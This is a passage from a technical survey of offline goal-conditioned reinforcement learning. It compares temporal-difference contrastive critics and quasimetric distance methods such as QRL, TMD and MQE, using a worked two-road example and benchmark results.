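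To handle many goals, the method draws a′ from the policy commanded to reach g, where g is a random state. The critic then estimates how likely the agent is to reach g when it is trying to, so it doesn't average over commands.

The update closely resembles Q-learning with relabeled goals, a common TD method that trains on a mix of next states and random states as goals. Practitioners usually have to tune the share of random goals. The weights in C-learning imply a share of (1 + γ)/2, or 95% at γ = 0.9. In Eysenbach and colleagues' tests, Q-learning predicted best at almost exactly this share, but its predicted probabilities still added up to less than one. When the policy being evaluated had not collected the data, C-learning's predictions were 14% closer to the true distribution than Q-learning's, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

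### TD InfoNCE in four steps

Zheng and colleagues derived the corresponding method, TD InfoNCE, for the softmax loss, in which the critic picks the real future state from a list of N candidates.

1. They split the loss. The real candidate is s′ with weight 1 − γ, and a state from the policy's future after s′ and a′ with weight γ.
2. They replace the draws that nobody recorded. The candidate now comes from p(g), and its term in the loss gets the weight w = p^π(g | s′, a′)/p(g).
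3. They estimate w from the critic. Under the softmax loss, e^f also contains the unknown factor c(s′, a′), which they remove as before, by dividing by the average of e^f over random states:

   w ≈ e^f(s′, a′, g) / [ average of e^f(s′, a′, gᵢ) over the N candidates ].

4. They stop the gradient, which means that training treats w as a fixed number. The weight stands in for a distribution to sample from. If training could also change w, the critic could improve its objective by shifting weight to states it already scored highly, without learning anything about the future.

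The estimate in step 3 depends on which candidates happen to be in the list. Suppose the list has four candidates, and only G can follow "finish". If G appears once, it gets a weight of 4, and if it appears twice, each copy gets 2. G's exact weight is 3.33. With hundreds of candidates, the estimate is usually close.

One round of the full algorithm works as follows:

- Draw N recorded transitions, and give each one a commanded goal and a random state. The current policy chooses a′ at each s′ for that transition's goal.
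- Score every state-action pair against all N next states, and train the critic to pick the right one. This part of the loss has weight 1 − γ.
- Compute w for every combination of a transition and a random state, using a slowly updated copy of the critic. Train the critic's softmax to match these weights. This part has weight γ.
- Adjust the policy so that its actions raise the score of the commanded goal relative to the random states.
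- Move the copy of the critic slightly toward the current one.

This critic also takes the commanded goal as an input, so it can predict whether an agent pursuing one goal will end up in some other state.

### Which policy chooses the next action

TD training by itself doesn't remove the dependence on β. What the critic estimates depends on where a′ comes from. In the two-road network, the value of "long" for G is 0.81 in every case, but the value of "short" changes:

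| Source of the action at B | Value of "short" for G | Policy that the value describes |
|---|---|---|
| The recordings | 0.18 | The averaged behavior policy |
| An agent that picks at random | 0.45 | That agent's current policy |
| An agent that has learned to finish | 0.90 | That agent's policy, which is also the best one |

TD training with recorded next actions is called *SARSA*, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It can join trajectories, but it still estimates the behavior value.

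If the agent chooses a′, evaluation and improvement can alternate without new data. At B, "finish" is worth 1 and "turn off" is worth 0, so the agent soon learns to finish. Once it finishes more than 90% of the time, the value of "short" exceeds that of "long" and the agent changes its choice at A. The online Monte Carlo agent needed more than 350 new trips to make the same correction. Here the ten recorded trips that took "finish" are enough, and one would be enough in this deterministic network. A route past five junctions also keeps its full value, no matter how many travelers left it, as long as the agent has learned which way to go at each junction.

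Changing the policy doesn't correct what the recordings imply about the results of actions. In the version of the story where the gate is open one day in five, the recordings still imply that "finish" always works. Using the agent's own next action therefore raises the estimate to 0.90, and the agent sets off for a gate that is usually shut.

### The experiments of 2023

Zheng and colleagues first tested the methods on a 5 × 5 grid, using 100,000 transitions from a policy that chose among five moves at random. They compared the predicted probability of each future state with the true one. All three TD methods (TD InfoNCE, C-learning and a table of future-state probabilities called the *successor representation*) had lower errors than the Monte Carlo version of InfoNCE.

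They then varied the amount of data from 1,000 to 10 million transitions. With about 6,500 transitions, TD InfoNCE was as accurate as the Monte Carlo version was with 10 million, which is where the paper gets its figure of 1,500 times fewer samples. TD InfoNCE needed 130 times less data than C-learning to reach the same accuracy, and about 20 times less than the successor representation. Based on an ablation, they attributed the lead over C-learning to the softmax loss.

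The ratio of 1,500 does not measure how well the TD methods estimate a new policy, because in this test they used recorded next actions, so every method was estimating the random policy that collected the data. The gain came from using data more efficiently, since a single recorded step can draw on what happened after other visits to the next state. Each method also trained for 50,000 updates regardless of dataset size. If the Monte Carlo critic needed more updates to benefit from more data, part of the ratio is due to this fixed number of updates.

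Two further tests on the grid used complete agents trained on 20,000 transitions each. In the first, the recorded trajectories crossed the grid in a Z shape, and the agent had to travel between two points on the same edge that no trajectory connected. The TD agent combined pieces of the trajectories into a C-shaped route and reached the goal, while the Monte Carlo agent failed. This matches the prediction for joining trajectories at shared states.

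In the second test, 95% of the trajectories took a long path to the goal and 5% took a short one. The TD agent found the short path, while the Monte Carlo agent followed the long one. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to TD's better use of data. They seem right not to blame the Monte Carlo target alone, because in theory, if the two paths separated only once and both always led to the goal, an ideal Monte Carlo critic would also prefer the short one, however few trajectories took it. The Monte Carlo agent must have failed either because its critic was inaccurate on rare data or because the paths shared states from which most trajectories continued along the long path.

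The AntMaze tests used larger networks and continuous actions. The scores are success rates in percent.

| Dataset | TD InfoNCE | Monte Carlo contrastive learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 84.9 | 79.8 | +5.1 |
| umaze-diverse | 91.7 | 77.6 | +14.1 |
| medium-play | 86.8 | 72.6 | +14.2 |
| medium-diverse | 82.0 | 71.5 | +10.5 |
| large-play | 47.0 | 48.6 | −1.6 |
| large-diverse | 55.6 | 54.1 | +1.5 |

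TD helped in the small and medium mazes, but the differences in the large ones are within the variation between training runs. The Monte Carlo scores come from the 2022 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues, so the two columns differ in more than the use of TD. Zheng and colleagues also added a cloning penalty and trained the policy on goals from later in the same trajectory. Since most of the start-goal pairs in these tests occur in the data, the gains don't show that the agents joined parts of different trajectories.

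### What the convergence proof assumes

Zheng and colleagues prove that repeated TD InfoNCE updates converge to the true future-state distribution of the chosen policy. The proof covers finite states and actions, with a separate entry for each combination. It assumes known probabilities for next states and random states, and an exact solution to the optimization in every round. It also replaces the average over N candidates with the exact average over all states.

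Under these assumptions, each round replaces the estimate with the right-hand side of the recursion. This multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, so the estimate converges from any starting point. The bound on the error halves in about 7 rounds at γ = 0.9 and in about 69 at γ = 0.99.

*C-Learning* shows that if the policy then moves to the highest-valued actions and the cycle repeats, it reaches the best policy for every goal. But the proof assumes that the learner knows where every action leads, so it leaves out the main difficulty of offline learning, which is that the improved policy may choose actions that are missing from the data.

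### Untried actions and rare goals

Suppose B has a third action, "wade across the river", which no traveler took, so its score is arbitrary. In a Monte Carlo critic, that score can mislead the agent at B, but the value for "short" at A still comes from recorded journeys. In a TD critic that takes a′ from the agent, the error can also reach A. If the agent prefers wading because of its arbitrary score, that score becomes part of the target for "short" and then affects the targets for earlier actions. SARSA avoids this because its next actions always occur in the data.

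The cloning penalty reduces the risk by discouraging actions like wading. But the data then partly shape the policy that the TD critic evaluates, so the critic's estimates again depend somewhat on β through a′.

Rare goals are also hard to train on, because their positive signal is infrequent but very large. Suppose a goal makes up one in 10,000 random states and the policy reaches it with a value of 0.9. Its exact weight in C-learning is 9,000, but it appears in only about one in 39 batches of 256 random states. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the weights vary most when the new policy's future differs greatly from the background data, which is when an off-policy estimate is most useful.

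They address this by mixing the two kinds of training, with weight λ on the TD loss and 1 − λ on the Monte Carlo loss. They recommend starting with λ = 0.5. The mixture worked better than TD alone on two simulated robot-arm tasks, pushing an object and opening a drawer. In those tasks the agents collected their own data, so the recorded futures came from earlier versions of the same agent.

On a fixed dataset, the mixture can bring the original problem back. The best odds under the mixed loss are the weighted average of the two sets of odds, so even with a perfect policy at B the value of "short" is

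0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.54.

This is below 0.81, and the agent returns to the long road. "Short" wins only if λ is greater than 0.875.

### Errors that grow with the horizon

A TD critic learns from its own predictions, so a mistake about one state enters the targets for the states that lead to it. If every update is off by up to ε in the same direction, the final value can be off by ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99. A Monte Carlo estimate can be noisy, but its errors don't build up this way.

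*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested whether this happens in practice. It compared two versions of DQN, a TD method, on fixed datasets. One version relied on a prediction after one recorded step, and the other after n steps. The one-step version had larger value errors and struggled on long tasks, and no choice of training settings fixed this. The datasets covered the possible states and actions evenly, so untried actions can't explain the errors. The experiment didn't include contrastive critics, but TD InfoNCE uses the same kind of recursion. Growing errors would also fit its lack of improvement in the large AntMaze tasks.

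Increasing the number of recorded steps n reduces the accumulated error because it requires fewer predictions in a row. It also makes the estimate depend more on the behavior policy, because the collectors rather than the agent choose the actions during those steps. With n = 2 in the two-road network, the recorded stretch after "short" includes the choice at B. A fifth of these stretches end at G, and the estimate is again 0.18 even if the agent would always finish.

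*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a broader problem with learning from short segments of fixed length, which can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even in simple deterministic environments with unlimited data. A learner that judged the two roads only by the first step from A could not tell which was better, since neither road has reached G by then.

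Some researchers have gone back to Monte Carlo estimates because of these errors. In *QHyer*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate behavior values directly, then train a second network to predict values near the top of those found in the data for each state. They argue that this can lead to an optimal joined policy. At A, though, the highest behavior value is 0.81, for the long road, so looking for the highest recorded value would not lead to the short road.

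Others have kept off-policy TD and tried to stabilize it. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, update the values of every goal in a finite set after each recorded step. The values often diverged until the researchers kept them between 0 and 1. On a small ant maze, where the agents collected their own data, the method beat all the alternatives, including Monte Carlo contrastive learning. On a larger maze, it did about as well as contrastive learning.

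TD InfoNCE has some protection against divergence because its weights always average to one over a batch, though it can still put weight on the wrong states. Zheng and colleagues list its complexity as a limitation, since it has more settings to tune than the Monte Carlo version. It struggled with two image-based robot tasks, sliding an object and picking one up to place it elsewhere, but it was the only method in their comparison with more than negligible success at them.

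### Generating future states

Newer methods apply the same recursion to models that generate future states instead of scoring them. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier models of this kind struggled beyond 20 to 50 steps. A basic TD version trains on the recorded next state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise on a state that the model generated from s′ and a′. Learning from generated states makes stability depend heavily on the type of model, as *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) also points out.

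Farebrother and colleagues use *flow matching*, which trains a network to move random noise gradually until it resembles a sample from the desired distribution. Their best version stops this process at a random point and trains the model, given s and a, to move the partly formed sample in the same direction as an earlier copy of the model does given s′ and a′. They prove that its updates are less noisy than the basic version's, by a margin that grows as γ approaches one. If the model fits its targets exactly in every round, it converges to the distribution of the chosen policy.

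Unlike the 2023 accuracy test, their experiments evaluated policies that had not collected the data. The researchers trained a policy for each simulated task, then predicted its future states from 10 million transitions that a separate exploring agent had recorded. At γ = 0.99, the mean squared error of the values in a maze was 8.7 for the improved flow model and 356 for the basic one. Two older types of generative model had errors of 1,257 and 1,822. The improved model stayed accurate as the average offset rose from 5 to 100 steps. The exploring agent's data were unusually varied, so the result shows that bootstrapping can work over longer horizons when coverage is good. The experiments did not test narrow datasets.

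*Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (Zheng, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the recorded next actions but distinguishes between the people who took them. It trains a flow model with SARSA and gives it an additional input, an *intention*, which a second network infers from the next recorded state and action. The method assumes that two consecutive steps share the same intention. It then estimates the value of each action under many intentions and favors the highest estimates. Zheng, Park and colleagues chose SARSA because it is simpler and more stable than taking the next action from a learned policy.

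In the two-road network, a traveler's action at B reveals their destination. "Short" has a value of 0.90 given the intention to reach G, and an agent that takes the highest value over intentions chooses it. The method finds the faster road using only recorded actions because it no longer averages the travelers going to G with those going to D.

Across 40 simulated tasks, the method improved returns over the alternatives by a median factor of 1.8 and raised success rates by 36%. On two tasks, the researchers also tested a version without intentions that took a single step of policy improvement, and it did much worse. The researchers acknowledge that two consecutive steps may not reveal someone's intention over a whole trajectory. The inferred intention can also represent something the agent cannot control. If the travelers finished only on days when the gate was open, the network could learn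 "open gate" as an intention, and the agent would choose the short road as if it could control the gate.

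## Quasimetric distances: from behavior distances to optimal ones

Temporal-difference training raises the value of the short road by letting the agent choose the action at B. Other methods constrain the estimates directly. Travel distances obey the triangle inequality, so going from A to G can't be farther than going from A to G through B. A *quasimetric* is a distance that obeys this rule but can differ between the trip there and the trip back, as on a one-way street. A critic built as a quasimetric can work out distances between places that no recording connects. But distances based on the recorded behavior also obey the triangle inequality, so the critic needs a further condition to find the best route.

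### The successor distance

To put every place at distance zero from itself, which a contrastive score doesn't do, Myers and colleagues (2024) compare two starting points:

d(s, g) = log p(g | g) − log p(g | s).

Here p(g | s) is the probability that an agent starting at s is at g at the random later time, and p(g | g) is the same probability for an agent starting at g. If the agent has already chosen an action a, p(g | s, a) replaces p(g | s).

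The count has to begin with the current state. A traveler at B leaves at once and never comes back, so a count that began with the next state would make p(B | B) zero, and its logarithm would not exist. Counting from the current state gives p(B | B) = 0.1. It also multiplies the earlier values for G by another 0.9, so "long" goes from 0.81 to 0.729 and "short" from 0.18 to 0.162. Travelers who start at G stay there, so p(G | G) = 1 and the behavior distances are

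d((A, long), G) = −log 0.729 = 0.316

d((A, short), G) = −log 0.162 = 1.820.

One deterministic step adds −log 0.9 = 0.105 to the distance, so these distances match the earlier figures of three steps for "long" and about 17 for "short".

Comparing the two starting points cancels the effect of whatever happens after arrival. Everyone who takes "short" passes straight through B, so the probability of being at B is only 0.09. Dividing by p(B | B) gives 0.9, which puts B at a distance of 0.105, or one step. Myers and colleagues prove that, in general, the distance is −log of the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal, and γ^T counts as zero if it never does. For "short", the distance to G is the sum of 0.211 for two steps of travel and log 5 = 1.609 because only one traveler in five went on to G. Under the best policy, which always goes on to G,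 the distance is 0.211.

A goal the agent can never reach is infinitely far away, as G is from D. The proofs also require a discrete set of states.

### Why the triangle inequality can't pick out the best route

Consider a policy that depends only on the current state. A trip from s to a waypoint w and on to g takes at least as long as the agent's first arrival at g. After w, the policy continues in the same way however the agent got there, so the average discount for the whole trip is the product of the averages for its two parts:

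average of γ^T from s to g ≥ (average from s to w) × (average from w to g).

Taking −log of both sides turns the product into a sum and gives d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). The policy doesn't have to be good for this to hold. In the two-road network, the distances for the recorded travelers and for the best agent both satisfy the inequality exactly.

| From | To | Behavior distance | Optimal distance |
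|---|---|---|---|
| A, after choosing "short" | B | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| B | G | 1.715 | 0.105 |
| A, after choosing "short" | G | 1.820 | 0.211 |
| A, after choosing "long" | G | 0.316 | 0.316 |

Going through B gives 0.105 + 1.715 = 1.820, which is no improvement on the direct estimate. A quasimetric critic can reproduce the behavior distances perfectly, and an agent that follows it will then take the long road.

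The triangle inequality does help when the recorded distances violate it, as can happen when collectors with different habits produced the data. In the counterexample by Ghugare and colleagues, nobody who passed through state 2 ever reached state 4, so the recorded distance between them is infinite. But state 3 is 0.105 from state 2, and state 4 is −log 0.45 = 0.799 from state 3, because half of the collectors who reach state 3 go on to state 4. A quasimetric critic that gets those two distances right must put state 4 within 0.904 of state 2. The optimal distance is 0.211. The critic has joined the two recordings, as TD training does, but it still averages over where the collectors went from state 3.

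An agent that has a different policy for each goal can also violate the inequality. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves that optimal distances always form a quasimetric but points out that the distances under an agent's current policy may not. For example, an agent might go straight from A to B when told to reach B, and straight from B to G when told to reach G, yet wander when told to go from A to G. A quasimetric critic cannot accurately represent this agent's distances, which is one reason Wang and colleagues designed a new training objective instead of adding a quasimetric to ordinary Q-learning.

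### QRL: pulling places apart

Their method, Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning (QRL), doesn't estimate how often anyone went anywhere. It counts each step as a cost of one, without discounting, and looks for the quasimetric that solves

maximize the average of d(s, g), subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′.

The average is over randomly chosen pairs of places. By the triangle inequality, the distance from A to G can't exceed the length of any recorded path from A to G. The path through B has length 2 and the path through C and E has length 3, so the distance can be at most 2, and maximizing it gives d(A, G) = 2. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain goes taut first. A second network predicts where each action leads. Adding the step itself to the distance left from there gives 1 + 1 = 2 for "short"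 and 1 + 2 = 3 for "long".

In principle, the number of travelers who turned off at B doesn't matter, because a single traveler who went from B to G limits that distance to one step. The result depends on the behavior policy only through which steps appear in the data at all.

The main theorem guarantees that QRL recovers the optimal distances if it can search all quasimetrics and the data cover enough of the environment. A second theorem covers networks that can approximate any quasimetric. If the learned distance across a step exceeds the step's cost by less than ε, the learned distances match the optimal ones up to a known scale and a small error for most pairs of places.

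Both theorems assume a deterministic environment. Suppose all fifty travelers at B had tried to finish, but a gate let one in five through at random and sent the rest to D. The recordings would still contain steps from B to G, so QRL would still put G one step from B. But "short" would have a true distance of 1.820, and the long road would be the right choice. The behavior distance would be correct, because the low success rate would come from the environment, not the travelers' intentions.

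Wang and colleagues directly tested the difference between behavior values and optimal values. They divided the states of MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, into a grid of 160 × 160 cells so they could calculate the true distances. They collected all the data with a policy that chose actions at random. The scores below are for reaching nine different states, scaled so that an agent with full knowledge of the environment gets 100.

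| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| QRL | 85.6 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric critic | 85.5 |
| QRL objective with a symmetric distance | 73.3 |
| Contrastive learning with a quasimetric critic | 72.3 |
| Contrastive learning | 53.8 |
| Q-learning | 22.1 |

Giving the contrastive critic a quasimetric form improved its score, though the plain version's results varied widely between runs. The quasimetric critic's values still resembled those of the random driver and missed the boundaries that matter to a good driver. On the original task of reaching the hilltop, both versions scored 83.9. Q-learning with a quasimetric did as well as QRL on the nine goals, but it learned more slowly and did far worse on harder robot tasks with continuous actions.

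In a set of simple two-dimensional mazes, QRL outscored contrastive learning by much more on a single fixed goal than on random goals. For random goals, QRL averaged 163 and contrastive learning 151, where 100 matches a hand-coded controller. For the fixed goal, they averaged 142 and 62. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contrastive critic did badly on the fixed goal because the agents in the data had not been trying to reach it.

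### Contrastive successor distances

Myers and colleagues (2024) combine the quasimetric with contrastive training in a method called Contrastive Metric Distillation (CMD). They define the successor distance under the best policy for each goal, but because they train on recorded futures, CMD learns the distance under the behavior policy.

CMD splits the contrastive score into two parts:

f(s, a, g) = c(g) − d((s, a), g).

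The network for d is a quasimetric, and c is an ordinary network that takes only the goal as input. The ideal c(g) is log[p(g | g)/p(g)], which accounts for how common the goal is in the data and how long agents stay there. With p(G) = 0.3, c(G) is 1.204, so "long" scores 1.204 − 0.316 = 0.888 and "short" scores 1.204 − 1.820 = −0.616. After training, CMD discards c and keeps d. A two-step version first trains an ordinary contrastive critic, then fits a quasimetric network to the differences between the critic's scores.

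The network's construction guarantees the triangle inequality. The network turns each place into a list of numbers, and the distance from x to y includes the largest amount by which a number for x exceeds the corresponding number for y. If one of these numbers is 5 at the top of a slide and 2 at the bottom, it contributes 3 in one direction and nothing in the other. The change in each number from x to z is the sum of its changes from x to y and from y to z, so going through y can never give a shorter distance than going directly. A second term adds a distance that is the same in both directions.

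Myers and colleagues prove that if the critic can represent any quasimetric, the behavior distance is the only solution to the training loss. The proof assumes that the behavior policy depends only on the current state. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when the data come from agents with different goals or from successive versions of one agent, because earlier actions then help predict later ones. Their critic also takes an action at the goal as input, and they shuffle these actions between examples so that the critic can't rely on them.

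One test of joining trained agents on recordings of four types of one-way journeys across a plane, then had them travel between random points. CMD reached about 80% of the goals, and the next best method reached about 50%. The quasimetric probably made the difference, because plain contrastive learning, one of the other methods, used the same kind of features.

On the older AntMaze benchmark, the one-step version of CMD scored 68.0 on large-play and 74.5 on large-diverse, compared with 48.6 and 54.1 for contrastive learning. The contrastive scores are again those published in 2022, so other differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the gap. These mazes are also a weak test of joining. Neither experiment tested whether CMD could prefer a route that most trajectories in the data had departed from.

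### TMD: making every action free to choose

In *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) identify *action invariance* as a property that optimal distances share and behavior distances lack. It means that a state is at distance zero from each of its own state-action pairs, because an agent that wants to take an action can take it. In the recorded data, reaching the pair (B, finish) from B depends on the travelers' habits, so the distance is −log 0.2 = 1.609. This is exactly the surplus in the behavior distance of "short".

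Their method, Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), corrects the behavior distances as follows:

1. Contrastive training supplies the starting distances. B lies 1.715 from G, and "short" lies 1.820 from it.
2. Action invariance sets d(B, (B, finish)) to zero. Since the pair (B, finish) lies 0.105 from G, the triangle inequality cuts the distance from B to G from 1.715 to 0.105.
3. A *dynamics backup* recalculates each action's distance from the states it leads to:

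   d((s, a), g) = −log [ average of e^(−d(s′, g)) ] − log γ.

"Short" always leads to B, so its distance is now 0.105 + 0.105 = 0.211. "Long" stays at 0.316, so the agent takes the short road.

The triangle inequality alone could have completed the last step here, because "short" always leads to B. It is too weak when the next state is uncertain. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, and each is one step from the goal. The distance from the action to either place is 0.105 + 0.693 = 0.798, so a path through it has a length of 0.904. But the action always reaches the goal in two steps, and the backup gives the correct distance of 0.211. The backup also handles the random gate, where QRL fails. When "finish" succeeds one time in five, its distance from G is −log 0.2 − log 0.9 = 1.715, so the long road still ranks higher.

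Unlike an off-policy TD method, TMD never has to choose a next action. Action invariance and the triangle inequality give d(s′, g) ≤ d((s′, a), g) for every action a, so the distance from a state is at most the distance through its best action. Myers and colleagues (2025) describe this as turning SARSA, which normally estimates the behavior policy's values, into an off-policy method.

They prove that, for any behavior policy that covers all states and actions, repeating these corrections leads to the optimal distances. The distances start at or above the optimal ones, and the corrections never take them below. The optimal distances are also the only ones that satisfy all the conditions. Unlike the proof for TD InfoNCE, this one gives no rate of convergence.

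This argument requires full coverage. The training loss applies action invariance to actions from elsewhere in the batch, including ones that nobody took in that state. If a network wrongly places an untried action at B close to G, the triangle inequality carries that error back to A, as TD training does. TMD also takes the recorded results of actions at face value, as TD training does, so hidden knowledge among the travelers would cause the same errors in both.

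The practical version adds the losses together:

contrastive loss + ζ × (action-invariance loss + backup loss).

In theory, the weight should shift during training from the contrastive loss to the other two, but Myers and colleagues kept ζ constant, at 0.01 for medium-sized locomotion tasks and 0.1 elsewhere. They chose these values based on how much joining and randomness they expected in the environment.

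### How TMD performed

The tests used OGBench, with six training runs per dataset. The "stitch" datasets contain short recordings that the agent has to join, while the "navigate" datasets contain longer journeys. GCIVL in the table is a TD method related to GCIQL. The scores are success rates in percent.

| Dataset | TMD | CMD | Contrastive | QRL | GCIQL | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large-navigate | 81.5 | 84.1 | 82.7 | 74.6 | 34.2 | 15.7 |
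| antmaze-large-stitch | 37.3 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 18.4 | 7.5 | 18.5 |
| humanoidmaze-large-stitch | 23.0 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| antmaze-teleport-explore | 49.6 | 0.2 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 32.0 |
| pointmaze-teleport-stitch | 29.3 | 15.7 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 |

TMD had no advantage over contrastive learning when the data contained longer journeys, but it did when the agent had to join short recordings. On antmaze-large-stitch, CMD scored 29.0, which accounts for most of TMD's gain over contrastive learning. CMD has the triangle inequality but not action invariance, so joining recordings seems to matter more there than correcting the averages.

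TMD's theory allows for random transitions, so it should suit the teleport mazes, which contain them. TMD beat QRL and contrastive learning there by a wide margin. But on pointmaze-teleport-stitch, it scored slightly below goal-conditioned behavioral cloning (31.5) and well below GCIVL (44.4). GCIVL also beat TMD on a noisy object-manipulation dataset, 26.4 to 19.6.

Some of the baseline figures, which the paper took from OGBench's reference results, look wrong. For antmaze-medium-navigate, the paper lists 29.0 for cloning, 12.1 for GCIQL and 12.3 for GCIVL. Its entries for humanoidmaze-medium-stitch are identical, including the standard errors. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) reports a score of 58 from its own GCIQL runs on antmaze-medium-navigate, so the 12.1 is probably a copying error. The comparison on antmaze-large-stitch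 looks more reliable, because contrastive learning scored 7 and QRL 13 in the 2026 runs, only a little below the baseline figures that TMD was compared with.

In an ablation on pointmaze-teleport-stitch, removing any part of TMD lowered the success rate, from 29.3% to 18.5% without the backup, 13.3% without action invariance, and 9.8% without the contrastive loss. According to the theorem, the starting distances affect only where the corrections begin, so the drop without the contrastive loss shows how much the trained network relies on recorded futures.

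The form of the backup loss also mattered. Distances are logarithms of probabilities. For a distant goal, the predicted and target probabilities are both close to zero, so the squared error between them is tiny even when the distance is wrong. Myers and colleagues used a loss whose gradient doesn't shrink in this way. It reached 29.3% on a teleport maze, compared with 16.1% for squared error.

### Multistep Quasimetric Estimation

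The corrections in TMD travel one step at a time, which can be slow on a route of thousands of steps. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the chain by using a waypoint k steps later in the same recording. Their method, Multistep Quasimetric Estimation (MQE), moves the estimates toward

e^(−d((s, a), g)) = average of γ^k × e^(−d(waypoint, g)).

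MQE keeps the quasimetric network and action invariance but drops the contrastive loss. With probability 0.2, it uses the next state as the waypoint. Otherwise, it draws k from a geometric distribution with a mean of 20 steps and places the waypoint k steps ahead, but never beyond the recorded goal.

As with TD targets that span several recorded steps, this brings back some of the dependence on the behavior policy. Suppose action invariance has already corrected the distance from B to G, and a quarter of the waypoints after "short" are at B. Those waypoints give 0.81. The rest lie past B, where only a fifth of the travelers are at G, and give 0.162. The average is 0.324, or a distance of 1.127, so with the backup alone "short" ranks well below "long". It would rank higher only if more than 87.5% of the waypoints were at B. The triangle inequality pulls the distance toward 0.211, so a trained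 network's distance is a compromise between 0.211 and 1.127.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this bias and accept it in exchange for better results on long tasks. Their theorem assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and data that cover them all. It guarantees only that the new policy is at least as good as the behavior policy from every state and for every goal, so an agent that always took the long road would satisfy it.

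The bias proved worthwhile in the experiments. On humanoidmaze-giant-stitch, where a simulated humanoid has to cross a very large maze, the waypoint rule made the difference between some success and none:

| Distance to the waypoint | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next state or geometric | 26.5% |
| Geometric only | 22.1% |
| Random, up to the goal | 18.9% |
| Random, up to 50 steps | 17.8% |
| Always 50 steps | 1.7% |
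| Always one step | 0% |

One-step backups are the least biased choice, but the version that used them failed completely. It also lacked a contrastive loss, which provides information about distant goals. TMD, which uses both one-step backups and a contrastive loss, reached 6.3% on this dataset. Removing action invariance, or replacing it with one of the alternatives that Zheng and colleagues tried, lowered the success rate to between 7.9% and 11.3%.

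They also built a "colossal" ant maze, 50% larger in each dimension than OGBench's largest, where reaching a goal can take 4,000 steps. After training on recordings only four meters long, MQE succeeded in 27.6% of attempts, while no other method exceeded 0.5%. Across 19 datasets, MQE averaged 36.3%, compared with 18.7% for HIQL, which uses intermediate goals, and 13.0% for TMD. HIQL did better on most of the tasks that required moving objects using camera images. The averages for CMD, contrastive learning and QRL are less reliable, because their entries for two manipulation datasets repeat those for humanoidmaze-giant-stitch.

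The robot tests used a real arm and a large collection of recordings, each showing a single manipulation such as putting a banana on a plate. Given an image of the desired result, the robot had to carry out up to four such steps in a row. In the table, TRA is an imitation method with contrastive features, and the numbers are successes out of 15 attempts.

| Task | MQE | TRA | GCIQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
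| Move one object | 12 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Move two objects | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Move three objects | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move four objects | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a drawer | 12 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
| Open a drawer and put an object in it | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The advantage was largest when the robot had to combine manipulations it had only seen separately. The tests included no other quasimetric method, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the multistep backup.

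### What an agent can reach in a short time

QRL limits distances only along recorded steps, so the network has to extrapolate how they change in other directions. In October 2026, Yamada and colleagues proposed ReQRL, which also considers all the displacements an agent could achieve in k steps, including those from combinations of movements that nobody recorded. For example, a car can't move directly sideways, but it can end up slightly to one side by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing.

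Like QRL, it makes distances as large as possible. In place of QRL's limit on each recorded step, it requires that

the largest predicted drop in distance over all displacements reachable in k steps = the time those k steps take.

If the predicted drop were larger, the agent would appear to approach the goal faster than it can move. Near a wall, a second condition penalizes distances that decrease toward the wall.

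This makes the critic independent of where the recorded agents chose to go next. ReQRL uses the data only to fit a linear model of how actions change the state and to map which places are open. It builds the map from the places the agents visited, so a doorway that no agent went through can appear as part of the wall. The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, treats the distance as locally linear, and approximates the effect of walls. Yamada and colleagues choose in advance which coordinates describe a goal, whereas OGBench's standard goals are complete states.

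ReQRL was compared with EikHiQRL, an earlier method that assumes an agent can move equally fast in every direction, and GAS, which searches a graph of recorded states. The scores are success rates in percent over ten training runs.

| Dataset | Contrastive | QRL | EikHiQRL | GAS | ReQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large-explore | 0 | 0 | 9 | 92 | 83 |
| antmaze-giant-stitch | 0 | 0 | 41 | 72 | 67 |
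| humanoidmaze-large-stitch | 6 | 3 | 63 | 82 | 89 |
| humanoidmaze-giant-stitch | 0 | 0 | 66 | 83 | 79 |

Some of ReQRL's improvement over QRL comes from its use of two policies rather than from the new condition. One policy picks nearby waypoints and the other reaches them, which makes long routes easier. EikHiQRL also works this way, so it is the fairer comparison, and ReQRL beat it in all four cases. ReQRL's advantage was also clear with a simulated car, which has to combine turning and driving. In the largest maze with short recordings, ReQRL reached 45% and EikHiQRL 5%. The comparison did not include TMD or MQE.

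### From the theorems to trained networks

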